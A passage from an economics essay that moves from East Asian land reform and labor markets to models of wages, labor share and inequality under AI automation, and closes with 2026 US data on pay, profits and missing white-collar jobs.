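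This fits Lewis's account of surplus labor running out, and Chu credits labor-intensive exports with helping to make Taiwan more equal. Exports, factory jobs and the pay of less-educated workers all grew together after the mid-1960s, which is strong evidence but doesn't prove that export policy was responsible. Wonik Kim's *Rethinking Colonialism and the Origins of the Developmental State in East Asia* summarizes the economist Dani Rodrik's argument that high investment explains most of East Asia's growth and that exports were a result of economic success. If Rodrik is right, the export subsidies deserve less credit for growth, but the factory jobs would still have narrowed pay gaps, whatever created them.

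*Rapid Economic Growth in East Asia*, a short summary of the region's policies, notes that governments tended to suppress radical labor activity while promising that wages would rise with output. Governments could keep that promise more easily when employers were competing for workers.

South Korea's government kept unions weak until 1987. Mass protests that June forced it to promise direct presidential elections, and a wave of strikes followed over the summer. Employers conceded large wage increases in the following years. Democratization may not explain all of these gains, because a booming economy also gave strikers more bargaining power, as wartime production had given American unions. The effect on the overall distribution remains uncertain because different data series show different trends in inequality after 1987.

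### Why governments could take land from its owners

Few governments have taken so much land from private owners while keeping private property, and unequal ownership alone does not explain why these three did. In 1930, 2.5 per cent of landholders in southern Vietnam's main rice region held 45 per cent of the land, according to Kawano, a distribution no more equal than Taiwan's. Yet Chiang and colleagues describe the later reforms in South Vietnam, India and the Philippines as only partly implemented, because landlords there had close ties to the politicians who wrote and enforced the laws.

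Landlords in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were politically weaker. In Japan, the occupying army insisted on reform, and each village elected a land commission of five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who owned their land. Korean landlords had discredited themselves by cooperating with the Japanese. Taiwan's Nationalist government had come from the mainland and had few ties to local landowners. All three governments and their American supporters also feared that poor farmers would turn to communism, which had won wide support in rural China by promising land.

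Huang disputes this explanation for Taiwan because the Nationalists were divided over land reform. Huang argues that the personal conviction of Chen Cheng, who became governor in January 1949, was decisive. Chen announced the rent cap in February, before Communist troops had crossed the Yangtze and when few people expected the Nationalists to lose the whole mainland. He had also tried to cut rents in the mainland province of Hubei during the war with Japan, and had failed. That failure arguably supports the explanation Huang rejects, since Chen succeeded with much the same policy only where landlords had little influence over the ruling party, though wartime chaos could also explain the failure in Hubei.

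The reforms then helped keep conservative governments in power. In Japan's 1955 election, the two main conservative parties won about 1.5 percentage points more of the vote in places where the share of households that had received land was about 25 points higher. The Socialists lost support in those places, although they had backed the reform and led the government during part of it. Chiang and colleagues conclude that people who had acquired property voted this way because they wanted stability, not to repay a favor.

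Some scholars think that land reform mattered most for growth through politics of this kind. Wonik Kim argues that it made possible the strong governments that later promoted industry, while most of Southeast Asia kept its colonial landowners. In his data on fourteen Asian countries from 1870 to 1979, those with more family farms were more likely to develop such governments. But only a handful ever did, and they had much else in common, including American aid. Kim and Wang also consider a political effect possible, but do not try to estimate what would have happened if the Nationalists had lost Taiwan.

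### Owning land and being in demand as a worker

Land reform changed who received the income from an asset. On the average Taiwanese tenancy in 1948, the landlord received 57% of the harvest for owning the field, and the other 43% paid for the tenant's work and supplies. Once a tenant family had bought the field and paid it off, they kept the whole harvest and no longer depended on a landlord or factory to hire them. But their income still depended on their own work, because the plots were too small to support a family that did not farm them, and South Korea banned new owners from renting out their land.

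Schooling and exports raised incomes only through the labor market. A village girl who could read, or who moved to a textile town, earned more because an employer wanted her work. The strikers of 1987 and the governments that promised wages would keep up with output also relied on employers' demand for labor.

Land reform mattered less to family incomes as Taiwan and South Korea industrialized. In Taiwan, farming's share of national output fell from about a third in the early 1950s to 6 per cent by 1988. The reforms had spread ownership of farmland, once the main asset, but the governments did not divide up factories or city land in the same way. By the 1980s, most families in both countries therefore depended mainly on wages.

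## Models of an economy where machines can do nearly all work

Most families in industrialized countries live mainly on wages. How they would fare in an AI transition depends on labor's share of national income and on how much each worker earns, and one can rise while the other falls. Economists have built several models of an economy in which machines can do nearly every job. The arithmetic is mostly the same across these models, but they differ on whether some essential work will always need people.

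### How accumulation divides income

The simplest model has two inputs, capital and labor, and an elasticity of substitution between them that never changes. It implies that:

Capital income / labor income = (a / (1 − a)) × (K / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

Here K/L is capital per worker as a multiple of its initial level, a is capital's initial share of income, and σ is the elasticity. The exponent is negative for gross complements (σ below 1) and positive for gross substitutes (σ above 1).

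Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and a capital share of one third. Capital per worker then rises tenfold, with no change in technology.

| | Output | Capital share | Capital income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 33% | 33 | 67 |
| Tenfold capital, σ = 0.5 | 143 | 5% | 7 | 136 |
| Tenfold capital, σ = 1 | 215 | 33% | 72 | 144 |
| Tenfold capital, σ = 2 | 296 | 61% | 181 | 115 |

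Wages rise in all three cases, even the last, where labor's share falls from 67 to 39 per cent. With only two inputs, extra capital always gives each worker more to work with. Accumulating capital can therefore make an economy much more unequal without making any worker poorer.

Rich countries have accumulated a great deal of capital since 1800, and their capital share has not fallen to anything like 5 per cent, although most economists put σ below 1. The usual explanation is that inventions have mostly saved labor, a pattern Trammell and Patel also note. If capital per worker rises tenfold and new techniques let each worker do ten times as much, capital is no more abundant relative to the work people can do, so the shares stay the same.

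### When pay itself falls

Wages fall only if machines substitute more directly for workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) separates AI capital from physical capital such as buildings and vehicles. AI capital and workers do the same kind of work, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between them. Physical capital receives a constant share of income, α, which Yango sets at 0.33.

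More AI capital raises output per worker, which tends to raise pay, and also changes labor's share of output. The change in the wage is the sum of these two effects. The table shows the effects of a 10 per cent increase in AI capital. The row for σ = 2 is Yango's main case, and the other rows apply the same formulas with the same starting income from AI.

| Elasticity between workers and AI | Output | Labor share | Wage |
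|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.38% | +2.06% | +3.44% |
| 1 | +1.38% | 0 | +1.38% |
| 2 | +1.38% | −1.03% | +0.35% |
| 5 | +1.38% | −1.65% | −0.27% |

The labor share falls once σ exceeds 1, but the wage falls only once σ exceeds 1/α, which is about 3 here. Between those thresholds, workers receive a smaller share of a larger income and end up slightly better off. So even if AI reduces labor's share, it may not reduce pay.

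The second threshold depends on physical capital because the calculation holds it constant. Workers have to share the existing buildings and equipment with the extra AI, and the more these matter to production, the lower the elasticity at which extra AI reduces pay. If investors built enough physical capital to keep pace with AI, the wage in this model would rise at any finite elasticity. Based on estimates for earlier machines, Yango considers an elasticity above 3 implausible. But a model with one constant elasticity cannot describe machines that take over one job after another.

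### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024) model that process in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform every task people can. The model divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines can do harder tasks. The tasks are gross complements, so the economy needs some of each.

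In the invented example below, 100 workers and some machines perform ten equally important tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and a machine is exactly as good as a person at any task it can do.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 400 | 250 | 2.25 |
| 6 of 10 | 400 | 400 | 2.56 |
| 7 of 10 | 400 | 471 | 1.99 |
| 8 of 10 | 400 | 500 | 1.00 |
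| 8 of 10 | 800 | 833 | 2.78 |
| 10 of 10 | 800 | 900 | 1.00 |

As machines become able to do more tasks, pay rises at first because machines are plentiful and people can concentrate on fewer tasks. It then falls as workers crowd into the tasks that remain. When machines can do eight of the ten tasks, there are 50 machines on each of those and 50 workers on each of the other two. Workers are then no longer scarcer than machines and earn exactly what a machine earns for its owner, which is 61 per cent less than they earned when machines could do six tasks. Doubling the number of machines makes workers scarce again and restores their pay. If machines can do all ten tasks, no number of machines will raise pay above 1.

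Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race. The dates in the second and third come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
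| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but never the hardest | Collapse, then grow again from about year 9 |

With the model's chosen settings, the wage starts at about 1.4 and falls to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds. Once wages have collapsed, output grows by 18 per cent a year in the baseline AGI scenario. The last scenario resembles Engels' pause as Allen modeled it, because wages recover when capital catches up with technology. This recovery happens only because machines never become able to do the hardest tasks.

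Faster automation is sometimes better for workers. With the same model settings, wages grow fastest when machines take over about 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. At higher rates, capital does not keep pace with automation, and above 18 per cent a year wages collapse. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a plain-language account of the scenarios, adds that wages may decline even if full automation never arrives.

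Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages. If a tenth of income goes to land or minerals in fixed supply, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. If machines also automate research, technology can improve so fast that wages rise even after labor is no longer scarce. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but do not model them together, so their results don't show which would be stronger.

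Society could also reserve some work for people. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest, judge and lawmaker "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But in their simulation of a government that limits automation to maximize wage growth, the lost output grows until the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what it could.

### Wages and the cost of computing power

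Restrepo's model leads to a similar wage by a different route. If reproducing an hour of a translator's work takes computing power that would earn 15 dollars in some other use, no employer will pay the translator more than 15 dollars an hour. If translators charged less, employers would hire more of them and free the computers for other work, which would push the wage back up to 15 dollars. Restrepo concludes that the wage, measured in computing power, stays at that level however large the economy becomes.

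Labor's share of income then depends on how much computing power it would take to do people's work, compared with how much exists. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The long-run limit might be 10^54, and several billion people would then account for a negligible part of total computing power.

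Some economists reply that comparative advantage will always leave work for people, since even a country that is better at everything gains from trade. Restrepo accepts that people may keep working but denies that their pay must grow. If AI did some essential tasks and left others entirely to people, the tasks left to people would soon be in short supply, and it would become worthwhile to automate those too. People can keep a task to themselves only if the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo's possible examples include the arts, hospitality and the work of academic economists. These jobs pay less than the cost of automating them, because otherwise someone would automate them.

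Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer than they were before AI. Any group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If markets already use everyone in the most productive way, leaving cannot raise total output, so the workers must earn at least as much in the AI economy as they would on their own. The argument fails if the zone needs land or energy that could be used in the AI economy.

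This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages because the two models start from different economies. In Restrepo's, people produce everything themselves, with no capital. In Korinek and Suh's, workers start with plenty of machines owned by others, so they earn 1.4 instead of the 0.5 they could produce unaided. The collapse cuts their wage to 0.5, which is also the least they could make in a zone without machines. Restrepo's guarantee is therefore weak for today's workers, whose pay already depends on capital they do not own.

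How quickly wages reach their new level depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a job gradually and workers have time to move. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task a group of workers could do. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes its effects easier to debate rigorously.

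### Whether accumulation still corrects itself

These models of wages do not determine how unequal people would be. Korinek and Suh's economy, for instance, has a single household that supplies all the labor and owns all the capital, so it has no inequality between households. Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay is about who owns the machines.

They compare capital with oases in a desert to explain why accumulation by the rich used to limit itself. An owner who digs a new oasis earns more, but if every owner digs, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else gains. Capital lost value as it accumulated because it needed workers to operate it. If robots can build and run other robots, each extra factory is worth nearly as much as the one before, so building more no longer lowers the owners' combined income.

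The American Gini coefficient for income, now 0.42 before redistribution, would first rise to at least 0.75, the Gini for wealth. Shares would gain most from automation, and Trammell and Patel put the Gini for publicly traded shares well above 0.9. They suggest the income Gini might settle at about 0.95 if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return.

They expect neither condition to hold, which would make inequality grow further. Suppose two families each own 100 coins. One earns 10 per cent a year and saves four-fifths of it, so its wealth grows by 8 per cent. The other earns 8 per cent and saves half, so its wealth grows by 4 per cent. The first family owns 87 per cent of their combined wealth after 50 years and 98 per cent after a century. Large investors may earn higher returns because small investors cannot buy into many fast-growing firms. Private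 firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. Kuznets also worried that the rich did most of the saving, but in 1955 he could point to forces that might offset it.

Trammell and Patel also expect the gap between rich and poor countries to stop closing. Poorer countries such as Taiwan and South Korea grew quickly by importing machines and techniques that made better use of their workers. If machines can run without workers, a large workforce attracts no investment, and each country's income stays roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Natural resources would help only a little, because they earn about 5 per cent of world income.

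Albrecht replies that a rising capital share need not reach 100 per cent. Investors add machines only while the return covers what savers want in exchange for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year, plus the value the machines lose each year. The return normally falls as machines accumulate, and accumulation stops when the return only just covers both. Rapid progress raises the return investors need because it makes last year's equipment obsolete.

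In the formula from the start of this section, suppose σ is 2, the capital share is one third, and machines at first earn 30 per cent a year before depreciation. As machines accumulate, this return falls toward 10 per cent but never below it. Savers want a return of 4 per cent.

| Value machines lose each year | Return investors need | Capital per worker when accumulation stops | Capital share by then |
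|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | It never stops | Approaches 100% |
| 10% | 14% | 25 times the starting level | 71% |
| 20% | 24% | 2 times the starting level | 42% |

Albrecht calls the outcome with no labor income a knife-edge, and reports that the writer Séb Krier reached much the same conclusion. That is too strong, because in the example capital grows without limit whenever investors need a return of less than 10 per cent, which is a range of conditions. Albrecht also concedes that robots might make new robots cheaper, which would lower the return investors need. But he is right that an elasticity above 1 is not enough by itself to produce that outcome, and that an economy could spend a long time in the second or third row.

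Inequality could still be very high in those rows. Albrecht uses the capital share as a stand-in for inequality and leaves out who owns the capital. If capital received 71 per cent of income and its ownership had a Gini of 0.75, the income Gini would be about 0.54 even if every worker earned the same wage.

### The tasks machines do badly

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think a few hard-to-automate tasks, which they call weak links, could delay these outcomes for decades. For example, a clinic with unlimited instant diagnoses can still treat only as many patients as its nurses can look after.

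Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much richer an economy would become if machines did some of its tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed:

New output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(ε / (1 − ε))

Here s is the tasks' current share of national income, and ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, so with ε at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2 per cent. Cognitive work, such as anything a remote employee could do on a computer, may account for a third. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth if ε is 0.3, the value they prefer, and by half if ε is 0.5. If ε is 0.75, output would more than triple. The result depends heavily on how hard it is to do without the remaining tasks.

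Weak links make the remaining work more valuable, but they may not help workers as a whole. Suppose an income of 100 is split equally among cognitive workers, other workers and owners of capital. If cognitive work becomes free, all spending goes to the other two groups. With an elasticity of substitution (ε) of 0.3, income rises to about 119, and if the cognitive workers find no other jobs, the other workers and the owners of capital receive about 59 each. The other workers earn 78 per cent more, but total wages fall from 67 to 59. If the displaced workers looked for other jobs, they would compete with the workers who had gained.

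Jones and Tonetti support their model with American data from 1950 to 2023. They estimate that machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. If no more tasks had passed to machines after 1950, the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth that extra capital and labor don't explain. They also suggest why the capital share stayed fairly stable for so long. As machines improve, the tasks they already do become cheaper, which lowers capital's share, while the spread of machines to new tasks raises it.

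The weakest part of the evidence is the rate at which machines took over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If the true rate was half that, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Looking ahead, they consider three possibilities.

| Tasks that machines never learn | Capital share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
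|---|---|---|
| A few per cent | Falls toward zero | Slows to the rate at which people improve |
| None, but the last tasks take forever | About 36% | Uncertain |
| None, and machines learn the last task by some date | 100% | Explosive |

In the first of Jones and Tonetti's three cases, labor eventually receives nearly all income, the opposite of what Trammell and Patel forecast. If machines in that case became infinitely productive at 95 per cent of tasks, output would multiply by about 3.6 and people would do the remaining 5 per cent. But Jones and Tonetti chose the cases to illustrate what could happen, because historical data cannot show whether machines will ever learn the last few tasks. Across the three cases, labor keeps most of national income unless machines eventually learn the last task.

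Much of the argument over weak links is about when growth will accelerate. If AI follows the past pattern for business as a whole, Jones and Tonetti expect annual growth to reach only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, income in their model becomes infinite around 2060. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

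Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, argues that automation could come early enough for growth to reach at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. Earlier automation would mainly shorten the period in which weak links keep labor valuable.

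Inequality among workers could grow a good deal during that period. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into those AI can replace, such as customer service staff and routine coders, those who build AI, and the rest, such as teachers and nurses. As AI improves, pay falls in absolute terms for the workers it can replace, rises faster than national income for those who build it, and keeps pace with national income for the rest.

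While firms are moving replaceable workers out of their old jobs, the ratio of builders' pay to replaceable workers' pay depends only on how productive AI is, not on the number of workers in each group. If builders account for half the cost of producing AI, doubling its productivity quadruples the ratio. Schooling narrowed American pay gaps by making educated workers less scarce, but in this model training more builders would not narrow the gap. The gap would widen less if AI were a monopoly, because the monopolist would charge more and produce less, but the economy would also be poorer. Korinek and Suh describe a more extreme case, in which a shrinking group of workers with rare abilities earns ever more and everyone else earns the same as a machine.

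### The older models under full automation

In Kuznets's arithmetic, inequality eventually falls because the better-paid sector keeps hiring until it employs nearly everyone. When that sector pays twice as much as the other and employs 80 per cent of people, the Gini coefficient is 0.089. If machines replaced half of its workers and they moved to the worse-paid sector, the Gini would rise to 0.171, moving the country back along the Kuznets curve. If machines could do the worse-paid work too, displaced workers would have no sector left to move to. Pay might become more equal as everyone's wage approached the cost of a machine, but most inequality would then be between workers and owners, which the two-wage calculation does not include.

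Jobs reserved for people could in theory become the new better-paid sector, but their pay would depend on why they were not automated. If customers or voters insisted on a human judge at any price, judges would stay scarce and their pay could grow with the economy, as Korinek and Suh suggest. If the work was simply not worth automating, Restrepo's limit on wages would apply. Restrepo doubts that many customers would insist on a person. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better artificial doctor because it lacked "the human touch".

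In Lewis's model, wages rise when the surplus of farm workers runs out. In the earlier example, factory pay then went from 13 sacks of grain a year to 20. If a machine could do the job for 13 sacks, owners who had run out of farm workers would buy machines, and pay would stay at 13. Profits would buy more machines, so the supply of labor would grow along with capital, and the turning point would never come. If a later machine did the job for 8 sacks, pay could fall below the 10 sacks that workers could eat on the family plot, and they would do better to return there. Most people in rich countries have no such plot.

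Machines might become expensive if energy or minerals ran short. This would not bring back Lewis's turning point, because workers also need energy and minerals to produce things. In Korinek and Suh's model with a limited supply of minerals, the shortage eventually lowers the earnings of both workers and machines, and the owners of the minerals gain.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, new tasks restored labor's share because people were better than machines at the new work. Korinek and Suh question whether new jobs require any new abilities. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, involves deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. If every new job recombines old abilities, machines that have all those abilities can do it as soon as it exists. In the earlier ten-task example, labor's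 share would then stay at 60 per cent instead of returning to 70, and it would fall again when machines learned the next task. Cheap labor would still encourage inventors to look for new uses for people, as Acemoglu and Restrepo expect, but they would not find any.

Full automation would also weaken Kuznets's four restraints on the rich. One was that most top incomes came from work and grew more slowly than ordinary pay. Top incomes would instead come almost entirely from capital, and ordinary workers could no longer raise their pay by moving to higher-paying industries.

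The rich also had fewer children, which let families who had risen through work or business take some of their places at the top. Without well-paid work, there would be few such families. Small families would then keep a fortune together, since a single heir to 1,000 coins receives them all, while four heirs receive only 250 each.

New industries also used to create fortunes that overtook old ones, and AI companies are creating new fortunes now. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI systems can found and run companies themselves, because the profits would then go to whoever already owned the systems. Old families could still spend down their fortunes, but it has become easier to set up trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital.

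The remaining restraint is politics. A government could tax the owner of a robot factory much as it taxed the owner of a mill, and Trammell and Patel see one advantage in doing so after full automation, when high taxes would no longer discourage people from working hard. But a robot factory, unlike a mill, would not need to be near workers, so its owner could build it in whichever country taxed it least.

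## Measurements of how far AI has replaced labor

The models of full automation depend largely on the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. Most published estimates are below 1, but nearly all come from data on machines that could not write, plan or hold a conversation. More recent figures on pay, profits and jobs show that workers' share of American income is at a record low, but they don't show that AI is the reason.

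### The elasticity before AI

*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020), the review that Trammell and Patel rely on, was the best summary of the American evidence before AI. It put the long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after corrections for weak methods and for publication bias, the tendency of some results to be published more easily than others. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimated 0.92 for the United States from 1954 to 2019.

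These estimates of the elasticity are all below 1, but they imply very different outcomes. If the capital share starts at one third and capital per worker doubles with no new technology, the capital share would fall to 9 per cent with an elasticity of 0.3, 18 per cent with 0.45, and 31 per cent with 0.87.

Knoblach and colleagues found that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor differ mostly because economists make different assumptions about technical change. Suppose capital per worker doubles and the capital share rises from 33 to 40 per cent. One economist assumes that technology did not change and calculates an elasticity of 1.7. Another assumes that new techniques let each worker do 2.7 times as much and calculates an elasticity of 0.5 from the same data. The first economist would expect further investment to lower labor's share, while the second would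 expect it to raise labor's share unless technology kept advancing.

A correct estimate of the elasticity can stop being useful when technology changes. If every delivery van needs a driver, firms won't buy more vans than they have drivers, even if vans get cheaper for fifty years, so the measured elasticity will be close to zero. That estimate wouldn't predict how firms respond once a company starts selling vans that drive themselves, because it only describes their response to cheaper vans of the existing kind. A survey by Knoblach and Stoeckl concludes that the elasticity depends on many technological and institutional conditions, so there is little reason to expect it to stay constant as AI becomes able to do new kinds of work.

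### An estimate for AI itself

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, made one of the first economy-wide estimates for AI in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*. They treated AI as a separate kind of capital and compared the prices of AI chips released in different years. After adjusting for speed, memory and power use, they found that chip prices fell by 97 per cent between 2013 and 2024. By their measure, the stock of AI capital grew from 15 billion dollars in 2018 to 625 billion in 2024, in 2019 prices, still less than 5 per cent of the value of US buildings and other structures.

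Luduvice and Pinheiro then estimated how easily AI substitutes for a combination of college-educated workers and ordinary equipment. The elasticity was 0.89, which makes the two weak complements. The wider margin of error they report implies a range of roughly 0.84 to 0.96.

This is weak evidence about the AI systems of late 2026. The chip data covered too short a period for the main estimate, so Luduvice and Pinheiro used spending on computers and related hardware instead. Their price series ends in 2024, before AI agents could finish a day's programming on their own. They also assumed that AI does not interact directly with workers who lack a degree, so the study cannot show whether AI is replacing workers such as call-center staff.

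Luduvice and Pinheiro's model suggests that the effect on inequality depends on how AI advances. The table shows the long-run results of three experiments. In the second, AI's weight in production doubles, which they compare to AI taking over more tasks.

| | Output | College wage as a multiple of other wages | Spending by owners | Spending by college workers | Spending by other workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
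| At the start | | 1.82 | | | |
| AI costs half as much | +1.0% | 1.85 | +0.7% | +1.8% | +0.4% |
| AI's weight doubles | −1.9% | 1.73 | −0.3% | −5.0% | −0.7% |
| Both | 0.0% | 1.78 | +1.1% | −1.7% | 0.0% |

Cheaper AI helps everyone, and college workers most. If AI also takes a larger role, owners gain and college workers lose, even though the elasticity is still below 1. The second row is hard to interpret because firms would not normally adopt a way of working that lowered their output. All the effects are small because AI still accounts for only about 2.4 per cent of income in the part of the model's production that includes college workers.

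### Pay, profits and growth in 2026

Labor received 53.0 per cent of American business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

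Much of the decline happened before generative AI. Crosby (2026) notes in *A new low for American workers* that the Bureau's figure for early 2000 was 63.9 per cent. Autor and Kausik, using a different series, report a fall from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019.

Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent, while hourly pay and benefits rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation. As in industrial Britain, prices may explain part of the gap. Labor costs per unit of output rose by 2.4 per cent, while the Bureau's figures imply that consumer prices rose by about 3.5 per cent. If firms' own prices rose nearly as fast, labor's share would have fallen even if machines had replaced no workers. Wages alone did worse than total pay, growing by 3 per cent over the year to November, compared with inflation of 3.7 per cent (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November,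 Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

In May 2026, The Economist proposed some early signs that would indicate AI was replacing labor on a large scale. GDP per person would grow by more than 2.5 per cent a year, a rate that the world's leading economy has never exceeded for long, while real wages stayed weak, profits jumped and many industries lost jobs. The magazine expected the disruption to appear in a recession, because almost all of America's losses of routine jobs had come during downturns.

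| Sign | Latest American figures | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per person above 2.5% a year | Total growth of about 2.2% over the year to the third quarter | Not yet |
| Weak real wages | Hourly pay and benefits up 1.0%, hourly wages down about 0.7% | Yes |
| A jump in profits | Up 23% over the year | Yes |
| Large job losses in many industries | 6,000 jobs lost in November, unemployment at 4.0% | No |

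The growth figure is an approximate average of annual growth rates over four quarters: 0.2 per cent at the end of 2025 (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), 2.1 per cent in early 2026 (Batten 2026, *U.S. GDP Growth in Q2 Unrevised in Second Estimate; Corporate Profits Surged*), and 2.2 and 4.3 per cent in the next two quarters (Bureau of Economic Analysis 2026, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*). The early 2026 figure predates a revision in September, but business output outside farming grew by a similar 2.3 per cent over the year. Growth per person would have reached the threshold only if the population had shrunk by about 0.3 per cent.

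A single quarter at 4.3 per cent growth is not enough to cross that threshold. Some of that growth came from building AI systems rather than using them. When the first estimate for the quarter came out, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) found that AI investment had contributed a large share, though much of the money went on imports. It attributed most of the pickup in growth to firms adding to their stocks of unsold goods. Productivity has grown 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, faster than in the previous decade but equal to the average since 1947.

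The rise in profits is the clearest sign, but it has several possible causes. U.S. corporate profits rose from 3.59 to 4.42 trillion dollars, or from 11.5 to 13.4 per cent of GDP, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). The economist Mark Zandi told EconoTimes that weaker unions, dominant companies, tariffs, lower corporate taxes and cheaper borrowing had all helped raise profits.

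Pay can also rise while the labor share falls, as in Yango's model. Autor and Kausik estimate that automation which cuts the American labor share by 1 per cent raises the average wage by about 2.4 per cent, because output grows by more than the share falls. The size of this estimate is doubtful because their formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so the result depends on the units. Counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, with no other change, would have made the formula show wages falling. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets, and warn that a labor share that falls because of market power would lower wages directly. Zandi's list suggests that market power explains at least part of what happened in 2026.

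### Missing jobs

If AI is replacing workers, the effect may appear first in the jobs that firms do not create. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US. The report finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from a lack of hiring, not from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

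The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, after a period of heavy hiring, and that would have slowed white-collar hiring even without AI. The Economist reports that American graduates were struggling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

Comparisons between more and less exposed workers avoid some of these problems. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite two studies from 2025 that seem to disagree. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations fell 13 per cent relative to other workers, after allowing for shocks to their employers. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that firms that adopted AI tended to employ more people, including in occupations that researchers expected AI to displace.

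Both findings could be correct. A firm that adopts AI may win customers from its competitors and hire more staff, while the competitors hire fewer, so total employment could fall even as every adopter grows. Firms could also be replacing entry-level hires with AI while keeping or adding experienced staff. That would fit the Burning Glass finding that the missing jobs are positions firms never filled.

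Overall employment shows little sign of the broad losses that The Economist described. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs in November, but AI can do little of that work. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by AI investment. Unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent partly because people left the labor force, which shrank by 1 million over the year. Discouraged workers may have stopped looking, or fewer people may be available to work. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, takes the second view and called the jobs report "awesomely strong".

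### More activity, little more output

Software is a useful test because programmers adopted AI early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

Jones and Tonetti's weak links would produce this gap. Suppose that coding accounts for 36 per cent of the cost of releasing software, and that the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and testing it, is 0.5. A 180 per cent increase in coding would then raise releases by 30 per cent. Infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56 per cent if people still did everything else at the same pace.

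Other possible explanations are that some of the extra code is padding and that users did not want many of the extra releases, as the flat downloads suggest. Whatever the explanation, measures of AI's effect on a single task overstate its effect on the economy, which may be why national productivity still looks ordinary.

### Telling a disruption from lasting replacement

Most of the usual statistics would look similar at first whether AI disrupts work temporarily or replaces it for good. In a temporary disruption, AI takes over many tasks quickly and wages fall behind, but workers recover as investment catches up or new kinds of work appear, whereas in a lasting replacement they don't recover because machines learn the new work too.

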